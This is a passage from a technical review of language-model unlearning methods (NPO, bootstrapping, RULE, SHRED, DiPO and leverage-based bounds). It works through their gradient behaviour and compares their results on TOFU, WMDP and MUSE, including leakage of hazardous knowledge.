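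$$w=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

The table shows how quickly it shrinks for two values of $\beta$.

| Target's relative probability $r$ | Weight at $\beta=1$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | almost 0 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | almost 0 | 0.02 |

This slows collapse because forgotten examples hardly move the parameters. But the weight is a single positive number, so it changes the length of an example's step and not its direction. In the earlier four-token example, gradient ascent lowered a memorised token's probability from 0.70 to 0.017 and raised a synonym's from 0.20 to 0.90. At that point $r$ is 0.024, and with $\beta$ at 1 the weight is about 0.05, so NPO would nearly stop there, leaving the synonym at about 0.90.

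The weight also depends on the probability of the whole response. Suppose a memorised sentence becomes a hundred times less likely only because its first word does. At $\beta=1$ the weight drops to 0.02 for every word, including a later word that states the fact. Weighted gradient ascent, a baseline that Li and colleagues tested, instead weights each token by a function of its own probability. On WMDP it scored the same as NPO on the hazardous questions and preserved slightly more general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 0.48 compared with 0.44.

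Limited pressure to forget can be enough when the training loss also includes a retain term. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO could forget 50% or 90% of the authors in TOFU and still pass the benchmark's statistical comparison with a retrained model, with a utility score above 0.55. They had to raise the weight of the retain term to 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task. They also measured how far the model drifted from its original predictions on the forget set. The drift grew rapidly under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO. They argue that a moderate, stable drift is preferable because the model can still write fluent sentences.

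### Pushing down likely alternatives

Suppressing one sentence can leave its paraphrases intact, so Li and colleagues also train against the model's most likely answers. They call this bootstrapping and propose a version for tokens (BS-T) and one for whole sequences (BS-S).

At each position of a forget-set response, BS-T takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result $q$. It then mixes $q$ with $e_y$, which has a 1 for the memorised token $y$ and a 0 for every other token:

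$$t=(1-\lambda)\,e_y+\lambda q$$

BS-T minimises $\sum_v t_v\log p_v$, treating $t$ as fixed during each step. With $\lambda$ at 0 this is gradient ascent. The entries of $t$ sum to one, so the gradient with respect to the logits is $t-p$, and a descent step of size $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,(p-t)$$

The logit of a token $v$ other than the memorised one therefore changes by $\eta(p_v-\lambda q_v)$, compared with $\eta p_v$ under gradient ascent. (The gradient formulas printed in the paper have the opposite signs. The paper's conclusion that BS-T adds $\lambda q_v$ to the gradient for these tokens is correct only with the signs derived here.)

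In the four-token example with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the top two tokens are the memorised one and its synonym. Their probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, so $q$ gives them 0.78 and 0.22. A step of size 1 raises the synonym's logit by 0.09, compared with 0.20 under gradient ascent. After the softmax, the synonym's probability is 0.24 instead of 0.28.

The synonym still gains, as likely alternatives generally do under this formula. If the top $k$ tokens together have probability $S$, then $q_v=p_v/S$, and the logit of a likely alternative changes by $\eta p_v(1-\lambda/S)$. This change is negative only if $\lambda > S$. Otherwise BS-T reduces the rise of the alternatives without reversing it. It does not reduce the rise of tokens outside the top $k$, so they gain more relative to the synonym than they would under gradient ascent. Smoothing $q$ with a temperature, which Li and colleagues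 allow, can lower the logits of some of the less likely alternatives.

Their measurements on TOFU are more favourable than this formula suggests. The log probabilities of the original model's most likely alternative answers fell throughout training under both BS-T and BS-S, but rose under NPO. The formula covers one position with a fixed hidden embedding, so changes in the embeddings may account for much of the fall. A large $\lambda$ may also account for much of it.

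BS-S deals with complete answers. It samples several high-confidence responses to each forget-set prompt and adds them to the forget set, either once before training or repeatedly as the model changes. The theory for BS-S covers only the case where responses are added once, before training. In that case, each added response pushes more strongly on the answer of interest the more similarly the network processes the two. BS-S does not check whether a sampled response contains the fact, so it may suppress a harmless wrong answer that a retrained model would give.

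On WMDP, BS-T and BS-S both reduced biology accuracy to 0.26. Cybersecurity accuracy was 0.28 with BS-T and 0.27 with BS-S. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they scored 0.52 and 0.54 respectively. Their advantage over NPO is mostly in general knowledge, since NPO scored 0.27 on biology but only 0.44 on MMLU. RMU preserved as much general knowledge as BS-S. These accuracy scores don't show whether dangerous answers worded differently became less likely.

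The overall gains on TOFU are also small. When a model with one billion parameters had to forget a tenth of the authors, BS-S scored 0.61 and NPO scored 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness. With eight billion parameters, the scores were 0.64 and 0.63. The retrained models scored 0.64 and 0.65 at the two sizes.

### Finding leaks and training against them

RULE, proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, also adds the model's own answers to the forget set, but only those that leak. It starts with an ordinary unlearning run. In each later round, it samples many answers to every forget-set question, scores them against the correct answer, adds those that score above a threshold to the forget set, and trains again. It expands the retain set in a similar way. The training step can use any unlearning loss.

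RULE nearly eliminated leaks on TOFU with GradDiff as that loss. The table gives leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
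| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |

The entropy penalty concentrates the model's next-token probabilities without specifying which tokens should gain probability. It leaked slightly more than plain NPO, which scored 0.745 at 128 answers. Partial model collapse takes the opposite approach to RULE, training the model towards whichever of its own answers a preference model rates as safe. It greatly reduced leakage but lost much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

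RULE's score of 0.041 is far below the retrained model's 0.622. Like BLUR-NPO, RULE does more than remove the forget set's influence, because it teaches the model to avoid the correct answers. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a user may be able to identify the right one by noticing which one the model never gives.

The TOFU test also uses the same questions that RULE samples from during training, so it does not measure how well the avoidance carries over to new questions. RULE did less well on MUSE-News, which consists of news articles that the researchers first had to turn into questions. Its leakage at 128 answers was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO, and its retain score fell from the original model's 0.32 to 0.20, compared with 0.30 for NPO.

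Finding leaks requires a correct answer to compare with. For hazardous knowledge, developers would need a judge that recognises any dangerous answer, including methods missing from the reference texts. RULE could then suppress the dangerous answers in its samples, but their probability would still move to answers nobody had specified.

### Naming a destination

SHRED and Distribution Preference Optimization (DiPO) specify where probability should go by building a target distribution over the next token from the model's own logits. Neither method needs replacement answers written by hand.

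Hu and colleagues observe that only some tokens in a memorised text carry its specific information. Names and dates tend to be less predictable than the words around them, even in a text the model knows well. Their method, SHRED, therefore marks part of each text for forgetting, usually the least probable half of its tokens. It skips the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because the model has little context for them.

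At each marked position, SHRED builds a target by removing the memorised token from the original model's distribution and rescaling the rest. A stricter variant also removes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. At unmarked positions the target is the original distribution, so the forget set also serves as a retain set. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to model. The gradient of that divergence with respect to the logits is $p-q$, where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ is now the target, so it is zero once the model matches the target.

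As published, however, the loss would be zero at the start of training. It compares only the most likely tokens that remain after the removal, and rescales the model's probabilities over those tokens. Because the model starts as a copy of the original, the two distributions would already match. The removed token must stay in the comparison for the method to work, and the working code presumably keeps it there.

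DiPO builds two distributions by changing the model's largest logits, for example the top 5%. It subtracts $\alpha$ times these logits from their original values to get a preferred distribution $\pi_f$ that promotes forgetting, and adds the same amount to get a dispreferred distribution $\pi_m$ that strengthens the memory. The table shows where each method would send the probability in the four-token example. The last column assumes that all four tokens count as top tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

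| Token | Start | SHRED, memorised token removed | SHRED, top 90% removed | DiPO, preferred distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Removing only the memorised token shifts its probability to the synonym. The stricter variant removes both tokens, but then gives the third token a probability of 0.90. Neither method uses the tokens' meanings to choose among them.

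DiPO has a further weakness, because its loss is a margin like that of DPO. For a single position it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_m\Vert\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_f\Vert\pi_\theta)]+c\big)$$

where $c$ does not depend on the current model. *Distribution Preference Optimization* argues that training moves the model towards $\pi_f$ and away from $\pi_m$. With both distributions fixed, the gradient of the bracket with respect to the logits is $\pi_f-\pi_m$. The model's own probabilities cancel, so the direction of the push is the same wherever the model is. In the example it lowers the memorised token's logit in proportion to 0.34 and raises the other three in proportion to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.06. When the model reaches $\pi_f$ exactly, the push continues in the same direction and carries the model past it. The sigmoid gradually weakens the push but does not stop it at the destination.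 In DiPO, then, the preferred distribution sets a direction and not an endpoint.

DiPO still gave the closest match to retraining on TOFU among the methods in its comparison. With 10% of the authors to forget, its forget quality averaged 0.86, compared with 0.45 for NPO with a retain term. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained model, so a high value means the test found little evidence of any. Both figures come from the training epoch with the highest forget quality. DiPO also uses its pair of distributions on the retain set, with the roles reversed. When the researchers replaced this part with an ordinary retain term, forget quality fell to 0.00003.

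On MUSE-News, DiPO left much of the knowledge it should have removed. The score for knowledge of the forget-set articles fell from 62.9 to 53.2, while the retrained model scored 33.1. SHRED nearly matched the retrained model on word-for-word recall of such articles (0.20 against 0.21), but its score for the knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.55 to 0.39.

Some of the showcase answers also reveal part of the target. The fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English. When asked which language she writes in, the DiPO model answered that her earlier works are in English but her newest are in Chinese. Another fictitious author was born on 9 June 1951. When asked for the birth date, the SHRED model gave 25 March 1951, while the retrained model gave a date in 1971. Both papers count their model's answer as a success.

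SHRED's effects on other prompts are also hard to predict from its targets. On TOFU, the average probability of correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.74 for questions about the retained authors and rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for questions about real authors. Hu and colleagues present the rise as a recovery of useful world knowledge. But unlearning is usually judged by how closely the model matches a retrained one, which also scored 0.07, so by that standard the rise is an unintended change.

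### Which destination suits hazardous knowledge?

When a model unlearns facts about a fictitious author, probability can reasonably move to a fluent wrong answer. Choosing where it should go is harder for a dangerous question, because the developer may not want the model to behave just like one retrained without the data.

Matching a retrained model would preserve any dangerous answers that the retrained model could work out from ordinary science, so a developer worried mainly about misuse would want to go further. A refusal reveals less and makes clear to the user that no answer is coming. But refusals can spread to harmless questions, as they did in the experiments with "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues consider such excessive refusals tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable output, but not if the aim is to imitate a retrained model.

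Confident wrong answers hide that the developers have removed anything, and could mislead a doctor or laboratory worker who asks about the same subject for safety reasons. A nearly flat distribution over tokens avoids favouring any answer but produces gibberish. It therefore seems best to move probability towards refusals for the most dangerous questions and to keep normal answers for the harmless science nearby. Developers would have to separate the two themselves, because the model's logits do not show which answers are dangerous.

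The token-level methods also set targets only for tokens that follow the exact words of the forget documents, so their effect on a user's question still depends on shared parameters. In a scientific paper, the unpredictable tokens that SHRED selects would include harmless names and measurements as well as dangerous details. Hu and colleagues regard WMDP as outside the method's intended scope, because WMDP's forget documents do not cover much of what its questions test. The main DiPO experiments used TOFU and MUSE, so they do not show how DiPO affects hazardous knowledge.

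### Bounding the difference from retraining

Another approach is to calculate how far unlearning can move a model's outputs from those of a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues give an exact formula for GradDiff in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Their formula covers any number of forget-set examples, while an earlier one covered only a single example.

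Let $X_r$ and $X_f$ be the inputs of the retain and forget sets, with one row per example, and let $n$ be the total number of examples. The matrix

$$H_r=\frac{1}{n}X_r^\top X_r+\mu I$$

measures how strongly the retained data resist a change in the parameters in each direction. The number $\mu$ sets the strength of a standard penalty on large parameters, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The two leverage matrices are

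$$K_{ff}=X_fH_r^{-1}X_f^\top,\qquad K_{rf}=X_rH_r^{-1}X_f^\top$$

The diagonal of $K_{ff}$ holds each forget-set example's self-leverage (how distinctive it is), and the other entries measure the overlap between examples. $K_{rf}$ holds the cross-leverage, which carries changes over to retained predictions. If $\rho$ is the weight of the ascent term and $e$ lists the retrained model's errors on the forget set, then the unlearned model's predictions on the retain set differ from the retrained model's by

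$$\frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{rf}\left(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\right)^{-1}e$$

Replacing $X_r$ in $K_{rf}$ with other inputs gives the difference on those inputs, so in principle one could check harmless questions close to the target as well as the retain set.

With a single forget-set example, the inverse becomes an ordinary fraction. Let $a=\rho K_{ff}/n$. Ascent increases the error on the example, and a larger error produces a stronger push. If $E$ is the final error, the part that ascent has added is $aE$, so

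$$E=e+aE,\qquad E=\frac{e}{1-a}$$

The amplification $1/(1-a)$ is 2 at $a=0.5$ and 10 at $a=0.9$.

The loss has a minimum only while $a$ is below 1. For several examples, $\rho/n$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$ must stay below 1. Zhao and colleagues use this condition to choose $\rho$. In their main experiments on images of handwritten digits, they set the product to 0.3, which would limit the amplification to about 1.4 in a linear model. Training was stable for all 330 forget sets, although the suitable $\rho$ varied by a factor of ten between some of them.

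The formula also shows that NPO's weighting can nearly remove the amplification. To a first approximation, a weight of 0.02 on the example reduces $a$ from 0.9 to 0.018 and the amplification from 10 to 1.02. In the digit experiments with a whole class to forget, NPO behaved much like GradDiff because its weights stayed fairly even. SimNPO, a variant without a reference model, had weights of about 0.0001, which almost eliminated the ascent, and its outputs stayed closest to the retrained model's. When the two methods' values of $\beta$ were swapped, each method behaved as the other had.

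In linear regression, one can use the formula without retraining a model, because $H_r$ and the retrained model's errors can be calculated from the original model and its data. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues replace the inputs with the gradients of the model's outputs and add a term for the curvature of the loss. The resulting formula is a local approximation around a retrained model, so using it requires retraining. In small image classifiers, predicted and actual differences correlated fairly well, at 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained examples, but the relative errors were 25% to 84%. These tests started from the retrained model and used weak ascent. In practice, developers must start from the original model, which can lead to a different solution where the prediction fails.

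For a billion-parameter language model, they calculated approximate leverage scores from the original model alone. The scores gave some indication of which retained TOFU examples unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler scores based on each example's loss or gradient did about as well, and none of them predicted the size of the disturbance.

Even a reliable bound on the logits would constrain long answers only loosely. If every logit is within 0.1 of the retrained model's, the probability of any next token can differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. Over an answer of 20 tokens, the factor could reach $e^{4}$, or about 55. A dangerous answer with a probability of one in a million would remain rare, but one with a probability of 1% could become common.

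### Tests beyond the original wording

The methods have been tested in different ways. Li and colleagues checked bootstrapped unlearning against paraphrases of the target answers and had a judge model rate the models' outputs. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RULE with repeated sampling. Hu and colleagues tested SHRED with reworded and adversarial questions about real people, and also trained unlearned models further on part of TOFU's forget set. Models unlearned with SHRED regained less of the forgotten material than those unlearned with NPO or RMU, but more than the retrained model learned from the same examples. *Distribution Preference Optimization* tested DiPO with larger forget sets and a series of removal requests. These tests show how well a model keeps its general usefulness, but not whether a determined user could recover the facts.

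Most of these tests used fictitious authors, news articles or facts about famous people. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues applied repeated sampling only to NPO and RMU, so their finding of near-zero leakage for RULE does not cover hazardous knowledge.
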